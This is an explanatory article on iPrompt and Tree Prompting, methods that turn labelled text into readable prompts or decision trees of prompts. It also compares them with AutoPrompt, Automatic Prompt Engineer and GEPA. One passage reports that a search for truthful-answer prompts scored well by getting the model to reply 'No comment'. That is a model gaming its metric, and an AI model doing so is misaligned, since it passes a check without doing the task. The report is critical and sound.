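# Interpretable prompting and Tree Prompting: the work of Jack Morris and Chandan Singh

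## The two papers and the ideas they build on

iPrompt and Tree Prompting are two methods for turning labelled text data into prompts that people can read. A prompt is text joined to an input before a language model (a program trained to assign probabilities to text) gives its answer. iPrompt, short for interpretable autoprompting, searches for one sentence that describes the pattern in a dataset. From pairs of numbers and their sums, for example, it should arrive at something like "Add the inputs". Tree Prompting arranges many prompts in a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, and uses the tree to sort texts into classes. Both methods leave the language model itself unchanged. Both also belong to interpretability, the part of machine learning that tries to put what models have learned, or what data contain, into terms a person can follow.

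John X. (Jack) Morris and Chandan Singh are equal first authors of both papers. Morris was then a doctoral student at Cornell University, and Singh worked at Microsoft Research. Alexander Rush of Cornell and Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft Research also worked on both. Jyoti Aneja of Microsoft Research worked on iPrompt, and Yuntian Deng, then at Harvard, worked on Tree Prompting. Morris completed the doctorate in 2025 and is a cofounder of the company Engram, according to a speaker biography from the conference organiser AI Engineer.

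The iPrompt paper was posted to the preprint server arXiv in October 2022. Microsoft Research's catalogue lists it as Singh, Aneja and Gao (2022), *Explaining Patterns in Data with Language Models via Interpretable Autoprompting*, naming only the company's staff, although Morris and Rush were also authors. A retitled version, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2023), *Explaining data patterns in natural language with language models*, appeared on 7 December 2023 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language. The second paper, Morris, Singh and colleagues (2023), *Tree Prompting*, appeared the same week at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it in the main proceedings, pages 6253–6267. Some references wrongly place it in Findings, the conference's companion volume, but the Morris paper that dblp lists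 there is a different one from 2022. The conference's online record puts Singh first, so *Tree Prompting* is also cited as Singh, Morris and colleagues (2023).

### Tokens, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model of the GPT type assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in turn. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. For an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ after a text $x$, the log-probability is

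$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, its probability is 0.125 and its log-probability is about −2.08. Values closer to zero mean a more probable answer. Log-probability is useful for comparing prompts because it shows improvements that a count of correct answers would miss. For example, a prompt that raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 10% is better, even if another answer is still more probable.

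Prompting puts a task into a form that a language model can complete by predicting text. An early trick for getting a summary was to add "TL;DR:" to the end of an article and let the model continue. An instruction prompt states the task or asks a question, such as "Return the sum of the inputs". A few-shot prompt instead gives worked examples, such as the inputs 3 and 1 with the output 4 and the inputs 4 and 7 with the output 11, followed by a new pair of inputs with the output left blank.

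Both kinds can get the right answer out of a model, but they differ in what a reader gets from them. The instruction contains the rule. The few-shot prompt contains only cases, and the reader has to guess what the model made of them. Few-shot prompts also run into a limit on length. A model accepts only so many tokens at once, and Morris and colleagues point out that this leaves room for no more than a handful of examples, even where thousands of labelled ones exist. (The limit was tight in the models they used, the smallest of which dates from 2019. Later models accept far longer texts.)

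Fine-tuning is the usual way to use all of the labelled data. It continues a model's training on the new task, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With enough data, fine-tuning is hard to beat on accuracy, but it requires access to the weights and the hardware to adjust them, and it normally means storing a separate altered copy of the model for each task. What the model learns from the data is also spread over millions or billions of numbers, so nobody can read it. A prompt found by search is a short string that works with an off-the-shelf model, and if the string happens to be a sentence, a person can check it against the data.

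### Why AutoPrompt's prompts were unreadable

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's answer a great deal. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) gives the example of a model that may fail to complete "Obama is a _ by profession" correctly but succeed with "Obama worked as a _". Any single prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. Jiang, Xu and colleagues collected alternative wordings automatically, by mining text and by paraphrasing, and combined the answers. This raised accuracy on LAMA, a test of factual recall, from 31.1% to 39.6%.

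Mining and paraphrasing start from text that people have written. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) instead used calculations from the model itself to choose the tokens. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in a blank in a text. AutoPrompt places each input in a template, followed by a few "trigger" tokens and then the blank. It searches only for good trigger tokens, which are the same for every input.

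For a label such as "positive", the method first adds up the probabilities of a set of words $V_y$ that stand for that label:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}}).$$

AutoPrompt can also pick these words automatically, and the results already look odd. For positive film reviews, its choices included "marvelous", but also "philanthrop" and "Cris".

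The search then improves the trigger tokens by swapping. Inside the model each token $w$ has an embedding, a list of numbers $w_{\text{in}}$ that represents it. The gradient of the log-probability, taken at one trigger position, gives the direction in which a small change to the embedding there would make the correct labels more probable. AutoPrompt scores every token in the vocabulary by how far its embedding points in that direction,

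$$w_{\text{in}}^{\top} \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}),$$

and keeps the top $k$ (10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments). The gradient supplies only an estimate, so the method runs the model on each of the $k$ candidates, keeps the prompt that does best, and repeats.

On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with AutoPrompt's prompt, against 85.2% with one that the researchers had written by hand. For the smaller BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. Fine-tuned RoBERTa still did better, at 96.7%. The best prompt for RoBERTa consisted of the review followed by the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which make no sense together, though two of them relate to films.

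The same thing happened when Singh and colleagues ran AutoPrompt as a comparison for iPrompt. On the dataset of sums, where a person would write "Return the sum of the inputs", AutoPrompt's top result was ">:Returns Adding togetherFont accomplish". A reader who already knows the rule can see it in "Adding together", but one who doesn't could hardly pick out those words and trust them. Part of the garbling comes from the set-up, since these runs let AutoPrompt choose any token in the vocabulary, including non-English characters. Most of it comes from the objective, which scores tokens only by how much more probable they make the right answers. A token like "Font" can therefore stay even if it doesn't fit the words around it.

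Shin and colleagues wanted to find out how much a model had learned before any fine-tuning, and a nonsense string that draws out correct answers is good evidence of that. The nonsense is a defect only when someone wants to learn from the prompt itself.

Other automatic search methods moved even further from readable text. Prefix-tuning and its relatives adjust lists of numbers that go into the model in place of words and need not correspond to any token. A few groups did search for prompts in plain language. Honovich and colleagues (2022) showed a model some examples and asked it for the instruction. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, whose paper appeared within weeks of the first iPrompt preprint, proposed a search that Singh and colleagues describe as similar to their own, though aimed at better predictions rather than at explaining data. Singh and colleagues' contribution was to treat the prompt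 as the result and judge it by whether it describes the data correctly.

### Two different tasks

iPrompt addresses a task that Singh and colleagues call dataset explanation. Given pairs of input text $x_i$ and output text $y_i$, the goal is to find a readable sentence that states how the outputs depend on the inputs. Ordinary machine learning fits a model to data to predict $y$ from $x$, whereas iPrompt keeps the model fixed and searches for the description. Singh and colleagues compare the problem to symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a table of measurements, but with sentences in place of formulas. iPrompt has a language model propose candidate sentences and keeps those that work best as prompts. It needs no gradients, so it uses much less memory than AutoPrompt.

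Tree Prompting starts from similar data, texts with labels, but its goal is to build a classifier that labels new texts correctly. The texts in its experiments include film and product reviews, news items, financial news and tweets labelled by emotion. A perfect one-sentence description of such a dataset would be of little use here if the model could not apply it accurately, and a tree of forty prompts may classify very well without providing a short account of the data. The tree is attractive for interpretability because it breaks a prediction into steps. In one tree for the tweets, the first question is whether the underlying emotion is love, and questions further down are about other emotions, such as anger.

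One variant of Tree Prompting combines the two methods by running iPrompt at each node of the tree to find a question suited to the texts that reach that node.

### What an explanation can be about

"Interpretability" covers several aims that are easy to confuse because the same language model may be involved in all of them. Given a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, someone might ask what separates the two groups. That question is about the data, and it has an answer whether or not any language model exists. A developer might ask how a particular model handles sentiment in general, such as whether sarcasm can mislead it. The director of one of the films might ask why the model labelled a particular review negative.

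In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, a position paper written after both methods had appeared, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of explanation. A dataset explanation describes the pattern in the data. A global explanation describes the model as a whole. Researchers look for one by testing what information the model's internal states carry, or by tracing how groups of its units work together, and they generally need the model's weights to do so. A local explanation accounts for a single output, and the simplest kind scores each input word by how much it affected that output. The paper's definition of interpretation includes knowledge about "relationships either contained in data or learned by the model". The "or" matters because a model can learn a relationship that does not hold in the data and miss one that does.

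The 2024 paper classifies iPrompt as dataset explanation, whereas AutoPrompt was a tool for studying models. Tree Prompting is harder to classify. Under dataset explanation, the paper describes systems that build a tree of explanations shared by all the examples in a dataset, and it counts them as partially interpretable. Tree Prompting fits that description reasonably well. But the path that one review takes through the tree looks more like a local explanation, since it shows which questions came up, how the model answered, and what label the answers led to. The tree doesn't explain why the language model answered "yes" at a given node, which depends on the model's internal workings.

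### What the authors promise

Singh and colleagues make two main claims about the readable sentences that iPrompt produces: people can audit them, and they transfer to other language models, where they generally work better as prompts than AutoPrompt's strings. They also make a modest claim that the method has potential for "scientific discovery", and try it on protein sequences, toxic chemicals and recordings of brain activity. They suggest that a scientist with a particular interest could steer the search with a template, for example by asking how a list of words relates to fear. Part of the method's potential is practical, because it needs a model of only about 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while comparable work used models of 100 billion or more.

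Interpretability is secondary in the Tree Prompting paper. Its subtitle is "Efficient Task Adaptation without Fine-Tuning", and most of its experiments measure accuracy and the number of times the language model has to run. Morris and colleagues say that "variants" of the method allow inspection of how a model reaches a decision, but they concede that the basic version, which puts few-shot prompts at the nodes, is hard to interpret. Inspection becomes practical when the nodes hold instructions or questions, which people or a search such as iPrompt must supply. For future work, they mention adding fairness or sparsity as a criterion for building trees.

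Neither paper discusses catastrophic risk from AI or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The verb "align" appears only in its everyday sense, as when a prompt fits the data at a node. The later 2024 position paper, which is about the field as a whole, does list safety and alignment among the reasons to interpret language models.

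## Finding a sentence that describes a dataset: iPrompt

iPrompt judges a description by using it as a prompt. If a sentence describes the data correctly, a language model that receives the sentence along with an input should assign a higher probability to the correct output.

### The objective

For a dataset of $n$ input-output pairs, Singh and colleagues score a candidate sentence $s$ by adding up the log-probabilities of the correct outputs:

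$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid s, x_i).$$

The language model receives the candidate $s$ followed by an input $x_i$, such as "Sum the numbers. In: 5 5 Out:", and $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct output $y_i$, here 10. The search looks for the fluent string $s$ with the highest total.

iPrompt's candidates are fluent because a language model writes all of them, although iPrompt doesn't measure fluency. AutoPrompt tries to maximize the same total score by swapping single tokens, which usually leaves the sentence garbled.

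iPrompt relies on the assumption that a correct description makes the correct outputs more probable. Singh and colleagues tested this on four arithmetic tasks with the prompt "Return the ___ of the inputs", filling the blank with "sum", "difference", "maximum" or "first". With GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), the correct word gave no reliable advantage. With GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion), accuracy on each task was highest with the correct word. They rescaled the accuracies within each task, so the results show which word worked best but not how good the models were at arithmetic.

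### The loop on a dataset of sums

The search repeats a short cycle:

1. **Proposal.** The language model receives a few input-output pairs followed by "Prompt:", and continues the text. Each continuation is a candidate.
2. **Reranking.** The model scores each candidate by the objective above, on examples that it has to answer from the candidate alone. The best few survive.
3. **Truncation and regeneration.** iPrompt cuts each survivor at a random point and has the model write new endings. The results go back to reranking.

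In the paper's illustration, the first proposals for a dataset of sums are "Combine the numbers", "Return the output", "Sum in order" and "Compute the output". The log-probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Round | Candidate | 5, 5 → 10 | 9, 3 → 12 | 1, 8 → 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combine the numbers | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −4.9 |
| 1 | Return the output | −2.9 | −3.3 | −2.6 | −8.8 |
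| 1 | Sum in order | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| 1 | Compute the output | −2.7 | −3.0 | −2.5 | −8.2 |
| 2 | Combine the numbers | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −4.9 |
| 2 | Combine the arguments | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 2 | Sum the numbers | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | Sum all inputs | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.9 |

"Return the output" and "Compute the output" fit any dataset, so they do little to make the correct answers more probable, and iPrompt drops them. It cuts the other two at random points, leaving "Combine the" and "Sum", and the model completes each of them twice. "Sum the numbers" now has the highest score, −1.3. This is 2.5 higher than the best score in round 1, so it makes the three correct answers together about 12 times as probable as the best candidate of that round did, since $e^{2.5} \approx 12$.

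iPrompt cuts candidates from the end, so the search preserves their openings. The useful opening "Sum" passes to both of its descendants. A candidate whose useful word comes last, such as "Create a function named 'sum'", loses that word at every cut. To avoid losing such prompts, iPrompt also keeps the best prompts so far, ranked by a running average of their scores.

### Settings

In the main experiments, GPT-J both proposed and scored the candidate prompts. At each step, iPrompt kept 8 candidates and generated 4 continuations of each, giving 32 to score. Prompts were 6 tokens long for all but the sentiment datasets, so many results stop mid-phrase, like "Predict the gender (F =" for a task about the gender of the person in a sentence.

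iPrompt uses several settings to keep its candidate prompts varied. Each candidate kept for the next step must begin with a different token, which made the prompts more varied and readable in early trials. Each step also adds some new candidates, in case all the kept ones came from the same mediocre prompt. A penalty on repeated tokens discourages the model from copying its examples.

Anyone repeating the work will have to guess how long to search. The appendix gives 5,000 training steps for the mathematics and language tasks, the ablation description gives a maximum of 5,000 data points, and the progress charts end at about 300 iterations. Most of the progress came in the first fifth of a run.

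### What each step contributes

Singh and colleagues tested the design by removing one part at a time, on ten mathematics tasks and ten language tasks from a collection they call ANLI. Here ANLI stands for Allen NLI, not the better-known benchmark Adversarial NLI. The tasks include naming a country's capital and finding the typo in a sentence.

The measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct explanation in the ranked list, averaged over datasets. If that position is 1 for one dataset and 2 for another, and a third dataset's list has no correct explanation, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

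| Version of iPrompt | Mathematics | Allen NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.557 | 0.278 |
| Proposal without inputs | 0.463 | 0.244 |
| Proposal without outputs | 0.539 | 0.255 |
| Proposal without any examples | 0.400 | 0.015 |
| Reranking with worked examples in the prompt | 0.071 | 0.152 |
| No iteration | 0.075 | 0.050 |

On mathematics, the search does fairly well even when the proposing model is given no data, because reranking still uses the full examples and a model will eventually produce words like "add" or "square". The language tasks are too varied for blind guessing, and the score there falls almost to zero.

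The fall from 0.557 to 0.071 is more surprising, because adding worked examples to a prompt normally helps. Here the model can probably infer addition from the examples and answer correctly whatever sentence comes with them, so a wrong candidate scores about as well as a right one. Reranking therefore has to be zero-shot, with the candidate sentence as the only description of the task.

Iteration matters because GPT-J's first guesses are poor. A single round leaves 0.075 on mathematics.

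Reranking also needs a more capable model than proposing does. With GPT-J in both roles, the MRR over all 20 tasks was 0.418. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter model as the proposer reduced it only to 0.399, but using the same small model as the reranker reduced it to 0.211. A weak proposer still produces something useful among its many attempts, but the reranker has to be able to follow the correct sentence for its scores to pick that sentence out. When resources are limited, it therefore makes sense to use a smaller proposer first.

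### How often it found the known answer

For the main test, Singh and colleagues added 20 tasks from Honovich and colleagues' instruction-induction collection. All 40 tasks have a known description. "Simple sampling" in the table means asking the model to complete a sentence about the examples, with no search afterwards.

| Tasks | Measure | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Simple sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
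| Mathematics | Top prompt correct | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| | MRR | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| | Human rating | 60% | 25% | 20% |
| Allen NLI | Top prompt correct | 37% | 7% | 1% |
| | MRR | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| | Human rating | 56% | 21% | 25% |
| Instruction induction | Top prompt correct | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| | MRR | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| | Human rating | 42% | 21% | 23% |

(The MRR of 0.69 on mathematics comes from different runs than the 0.557 in the ablations.)

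iPrompt is far ahead of both alternatives, though on the language tasks its first choice is wrong more often than right. What counts as "correct" is also generous. A prompt passes if it contains one of a set of keywords for the task, which for addition are "add", "sum" and "+". This makes the test cheap and repeatable, but it takes no account of the rest of the sentence. One Allen NLI task asks whether a dish is vegetarian, and iPrompt's top prompt was "Are you a vegetarian?" The topic is right, but the question is about a person. A check for the word "vegetarian" would pass it all the same. The test can also err in the other direction: "Give the total" describes addition perfectly well and contains none of the three keywords.

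The human ratings partly address this problem. Four PhD students in machine learning, who were not involved in the study, compared each top prompt with the known description and rated "how interpretable and accurate" it was from 1 to 5. Because a single rating covered both qualities, a clear but wrong sentence could get the same mark as a clumsy but correct one. Singh and colleagues normalised the ratings to percentages without giving the formula. If they divided by 5, the lowest possible score is 20%, which is about what AutoPrompt and simple sampling received.

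### Rules that the model cannot follow

iPrompt cannot recognise a correct description that its language model is unable to use. When Singh and colleagues plotted recovery against the model's accuracy with the known correct prompt, iPrompt did well on tasks that the model could do and badly on many that it couldn't. GPT-J's average accuracy with the correct prompt was 54.0% on mathematics and only 9.0% on Allen NLI.

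The top prompt was correct for 37% of the Allen NLI tasks, which is perhaps surprising given the 9.0% accuracy. Part of the reason may be that accuracy counts only exact answers, while reranking uses log-probability. A description can score better by making the right answer more likely, even if the model would still give a wrong one. Even so, the best prompt the search found for translation from English to German was "You are a lawyer practicing in".

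Because of this limit, a failed search may mean either that the data have no simple pattern or that the pattern is one the model can't handle, and the output looks much the same in both cases. If a plausible description is already available, running the model with it first will show whether the model can do the task at all.

### Describing the labels instead of the texts

A different failure appeared on 54 datasets from Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues. Each dataset contrasts two groups of texts, with the output "yes" for one group and "no" for the other. A useful explanation would say how the groups differ, such as in topic or opinion. With GPT-J, iPrompt's top prompts included "contains 'no' or output", "tweet mentions yes" and "phrase starts with 'no',". These prompts describe the two possible answers but leave out what the texts are about.

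The scoring probably explains this. Singh and colleagues computed the log-probability over the model's whole vocabulary, not just over the two labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 5% each before it has a useful prompt. A prompt that only mentions the two words might raise each to 45%. That improves the log-probability of the correct answer by $\ln(0.45/0.05) \approx 2.2$ per example, although the model still can't tell the groups apart. Describing the real difference might then raise the correct answer to 80%, which adds only about 0.6. The search therefore finds the two words first, and with six tokens it may have no room left to describe the difference.

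Scoring "yes" only against "no" would remove the easy gain. This is an obvious change to try for any dataset with fixed labels, though it would not guarantee a good explanation, because the model must still be able to use the explanation.

Singh and colleagues also ran these datasets with Galactica, a 6.7-billion-parameter model for scientific text. The MRR was 0.064 for iPrompt and 0.066 for simple sampling, so the search did not help. On the other three collections it had helped Galactica considerably, for example raising the MRR from 0.085 to 0.39 on Allen NLI. Individual results suggest that on these datasets the search sometimes produced worse prompts. For one dataset, simple sampling gave "says that climate issues have worsened", which at least names a topic, whereas iPrompt's top prompt was "string isn't in English".

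### A similar search with accuracy as its aim

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes Automatic Prompt Engineer, a method with nearly the same parts. A language model receives examples and proposes instructions, 50 by default. The method tests them all on a small part of the data, then tests only the promising ones further. Zhou and colleagues tried log-probability as the score, but preferred the share of correct answers because it agreed better with accuracy on new data. The chosen instructions did as well as human-written ones or better on 24 instruction-induction tasks.

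Zhou and colleagues also tried iteration, asking the model for variants of the best instructions, but it helped only marginally and they left it out of the standard method. Iteration mattered much more in iPrompt's ablations, where stopping after one round made the results far worse, because iPrompt started with weaker proposals. Zhou and colleagues used InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, and on an easy task all 250 of its sampled proposals worked reasonably well. iPrompt used GPT-J, which is much smaller and had no such training, so its first proposals needed more improvement.

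The difference in aim is clearest in an instruction that Zhou and colleagues found for arithmetic problems. It begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way", and it raised accuracy on one set of problems from 78.7% to 82.0%. But it doesn't explain the dataset, because it would suit almost any problem that takes several steps. When they searched for instructions that produce truthful answers, some scored well by leading the model to reply "No comment", which was not the intended result.

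### Prompt search since 2025

Later methods mostly followed Zhou and colleagues in pursuing accuracy. OPRO (2023) gives a language model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. MIPROv2 (2024) chooses instructions and worked examples together. The usual reference point now is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for systems that may contain several prompts.

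GEPA starts from a simple prompt and runs it on a small batch of tasks. A language model then receives the full record of the run, including the reasoning, the answers and any feedback from the scoring program, such as a compiler's error message. The model diagnoses the failures and writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

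GEPA uses a "Pareto" rule to choose which prompt to revise next. For each validation example, it records which prompts in the pool score highest. It discards any prompt that another matches or beats on every example, then picks at random from the rest, favouring those that score highest on more examples. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive because it handles a few examples that the others fail. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the current best prompt and 5.1 for keeping a short list of the best prompts.

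On six tasks with the same model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while MIPROv2 raised it to 47.8. A form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights reached 48.9 with about six times as many trial runs, though it did better than GEPA on competition mathematics.

Independent results are more mixed. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two recent reasoning models. It raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Neither model improved on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and for Qwen the search returned the prompt it had started with.

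Giummarra and colleagues also estimate how much of a gain can come from luck. If a search tries $k$ prompts on the same $n$ examples and none is truly better than the original, the best of them will still appear better by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{2 \ln k},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference in score between the new prompt and the old. In one run with 9 prompts and 100 examples, this came to 3.8 points. GEPA's winner had gained 1.3 points, and on new questions it did slightly worse than the original. The formula treats the prompts as independent, which they aren't, so it is only a rough guide. But the problem applies to any search that keeps the best of many candidates, and iPrompt scores 32 at every step.

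Very small datasets make things worse. In *MAGE* (2026), Prateek Singh (not the Chandan Singh of iPrompt) tested several methods on arithmetic problems with only 30 training examples. OPRO returned its starting prompt in all five runs, with 62.4% accuracy. A re-implementation of GEPA fell to 34.0%, apparently because the rules it wrote for a few failures didn't carry over to other problems. A fixed, hand-written prompt reached 70.0%. The test had only 50 questions and used one author's version of GEPA, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they are a good reason to keep the original prompt as a comparison.

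No single method has displaced the others. *PrefPO* (2026) introduces an optimiser that came first on four of nine tasks, while MIPROv2 came first on three and GEPA on two. *Explore More, Validate Less* (October 2026) still used GEPA and MIPROv2 as its reference methods for prompt search.

Current methods still follow much of iPrompt's outline. A language model writes candidates, scores on the data determine which are kept, and the search repeats while trying to keep the candidates varied. But instead of truncating a candidate at random and having the model continue it, current methods have the model revise it based on its errors. This is possible because current models can work out why a sentence failed, which GPT-J could hardly have done. Current methods also mostly score candidates by task performance rather than log-probability.

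For explaining datasets, the most important change is that the limit on prompt length has gone too. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA expanded a hand-written prompt from 358 tokens to 1,599 and improved two measures of tool use by 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points. GEPA's prompts are readable, and Agrawal and colleagues found them up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, which include worked examples. But they read like manuals. One for a question-answering system combines general advice on writing search queries with a tip that mentions the population of Madeira. Someone looking for a pattern in the data would have to work out which instructions reflect it, whereas iPrompt's six-token prompts leave little to sort through.

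## Classifying text with a decision tree of prompts

In Tree Prompting, the language model answers one small question at a time, and the labelled data determine which questions it is given and in what order.

### Building the tree

The method starts with a pool of candidate prompts. The example in Morris and colleagues' code has five, including "This movie is" and "The plot of the movie was really". The program joins each prompt to each training review and runs GPT-2 on the combined text. A verbalizer then turns the model's output into a discrete answer. In this example, it compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word and records the more probable one. If the prompt is a question, it can compare "yes" and "no" instead. For commercial models that don't provide probabilities, the verbalizer can look for the words in the model's text output.

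Each review is now a row of yes/no values, one per prompt, and the rest is a standard decision-tree algorithm from 1984 called CART. It looks for the prompt whose answers best separate the classes. To do so it needs a measure of how mixed a group of texts $D$ is, and the usual choice is Gini impurity,

$$\text{Gini}(D) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of texts in the group that belong to class $k$. This is the probability that two random draws from the group have different labels. It is 0 if all the texts have the same label and 0.5 if two classes are equally common. The score of a prompt is the average impurity of its "yes" and "no" groups, weighted by their sizes, and the lowest score wins.

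Take 100 reviews, half of them positive, and two prompts with invented results:

| Prompt | "Yes" group | Gini | "No" group | Gini | Weighted Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 positive, 10 negative | 0.32 | 10 positive, 40 negative | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| B | 20 positive, 0 negative | 0 | 30 positive, 50 negative | 0.469 | 0.375 |

CART chooses A. Every review in B's "yes" group is positive, but B leaves the other 80 reviews almost as mixed as they were at the start.

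The algorithm then repeats the search in each branch, using only the texts that reached it. A's "yes" branch has 40 positive and 10 negative reviews. A third prompt that sends 38 of the positive reviews and 2 of the negative ones to the same side would reduce the impurity there from 0.32 to 0.14. A branch stops growing when no prompt reduces its impurity or when the tree reaches a size limit. Each group at the end of a branch, called a leaf, takes the label of the majority of its training texts.

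Because the labels come from the data, the model's answers only need to be informative, even if they are backwards. With a single few-shot prompt, GPT-2 Medium labelled only 22.1% of the IMDB film reviews correctly, much worse than guessing between two classes. A tree could make good use of such a prompt by treating "positive" as a sign of a negative review.

A new text follows one path from the top of the tree to a leaf. A full tree of depth 5 holds 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 prompts, but classifying a text takes only 5 calls to the language model. Training takes far more, since running a pool of 40 prompts on the 25,000 IMDB training reviews takes a million calls before CART makes its first split.

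In the example with five prompts, the tree labelled 70% of 100 validation reviews correctly, and the best single prompt scored 65%, apparently on the training reviews. The difference isn't strong evidence that the tree is better, because the scores seem to come from different reviews and chance alone typically moves a score on 100 reviews by 4 or 5 points.

### Where the prompts come from

By default, the candidates are few-shot prompts made of random labelled examples from the training data. Because the prompts contain different examples, they tend to make different mistakes, which makes them useful to combine in a tree. These prompts don't have to be written by hand, but they are hard to interpret.

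Instruction prompts are easier to read. Morris and colleagues took their instructions from PromptSource, a public collection of human-written prompts, and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase them to enlarge the pool. This variant takes more human work because each new dataset needs new instructions.

On four datasets, using GPT-2 Small and an average of at most five calls per text, trees of instruction prompts scored 86.6 and trees of few-shot prompts scored 73.4. These scores appear to be ROC AUC rather than accuracy, since they match the ROC AUC values in the paper's appendix. With two classes, ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, and guessing gives 50.

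Morris and colleagues conclude that instruction prompts generally perform better, but their appendix results for the larger GPT-J don't support this. On the same four datasets, GPT-J's trees averaged about 90 with instructions and 91 with one-shot prompts, which did better on three of the four. The readable instructions improved the weaker model's results a great deal but may have slightly lowered GPT-J's.

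Dynamic prompts come from running iPrompt at each node, so a tree needs as many prompt searches as it has nodes.

A further variant replaces the verbalizer with a method from *kNN Prompting* (2023), which runs a prompt on a set of labelled texts and stores the model's output probabilities for each. A new text receives the label of the stored text whose probabilities are most similar, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Morris and colleagues turned these labels into yes/no features, such as whether the nearest text is about sport, and built trees from them. With GPT-2 Large, the trees averaged 82.1% accuracy on ten datasets, against 81.6% for the nearest-neighbour method alone. (The results table appears to swap the headings SUBJ and RTE, and also MPQA and TREC, judging by the training set sizes. The averages are unaffected.)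 The variant needs access to the model's probabilities, and its nodes are hard to interpret because they show only that the model reacted similarly to two texts.

Morris and colleagues also combined 100 small trees into an ensemble using gradient boosting, which fits each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. All the trees share one pool of prompts, so the program computes each answer only once. The ensemble was usually the most accurate variant, but it needs up to 40 calls per text, and its prediction is a sum over 100 trees rather than a single path a person could follow.

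### Accuracy on 13 datasets

The main experiments cover 13 datasets, including film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia entries. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the average number of calls per text in brackets.

| Language model | One few-shot prompt (1) | Greedy ensemble (40) | Boosted prompts (40) | Single tree | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 45.6 | 57.8 | 62.9 | 66.7 (8.8) | 68.3 (32.6) |
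| GPT-2 Medium | 45.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 | 75.3 (6.2) | 76.5 (35.5) |
| GPT-2 Large | 51.4 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 77.6 (7.8) | 79.3 (35.7) |
| GPT-J | 69.7 | 80.4 | 76.1 | 82.9 (8.9) | 84.0 (32.3) |
| Llama-2 7B | 73.1 | 81.4 | 75.4 | 84.8 (6.6) | 85.9 (35.4) |

The greedy ensemble adds prompts in order of their cross-validation accuracy. The boosted prompts follow the approach of *PromptBoosting* (Hou, O'Connor and colleagues, 2023), which chooses each new prompt mainly for the texts that earlier ones got wrong.

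With GPT-J, Tree Prompting is 13.2 points more accurate than a single few-shot prompt, but some of that gain comes from using labelled data to pick good prompts. The greedy ensemble also does this, so it is a fairer comparison. With GPT-J, the tree is 2.5 points more accurate than the greedy ensemble and makes less than a quarter as many calls.

The tree's average lead over boosted prompts depends heavily on one dataset, DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. Boosting with GPT-J scored 22.3% on it, while the tree scored 97.5%. Without DBpedia, the average lead falls from 6.8 points to 1.1.

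A tree also cannot make up for an ability that the language model lacks. On SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, GPT-2 Small stayed at 50.4% accuracy with the tree, no better than guessing. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the GPT-J tree reached only 59.8%.

Morris and colleagues also compared small models prompted through decision trees with the much larger GPT-3. GPT-J with boosted trees of instruction prompts averaged 89.9% accuracy on four datasets. GPT-3 averaged 72.1% with a single instruction and 75.9% with an automatic prompt search. But GPT-3 had no labelled data when given the single instruction, and GPT-J could use up to 40 prompts per text, so the difference is not due to the tree structure alone.

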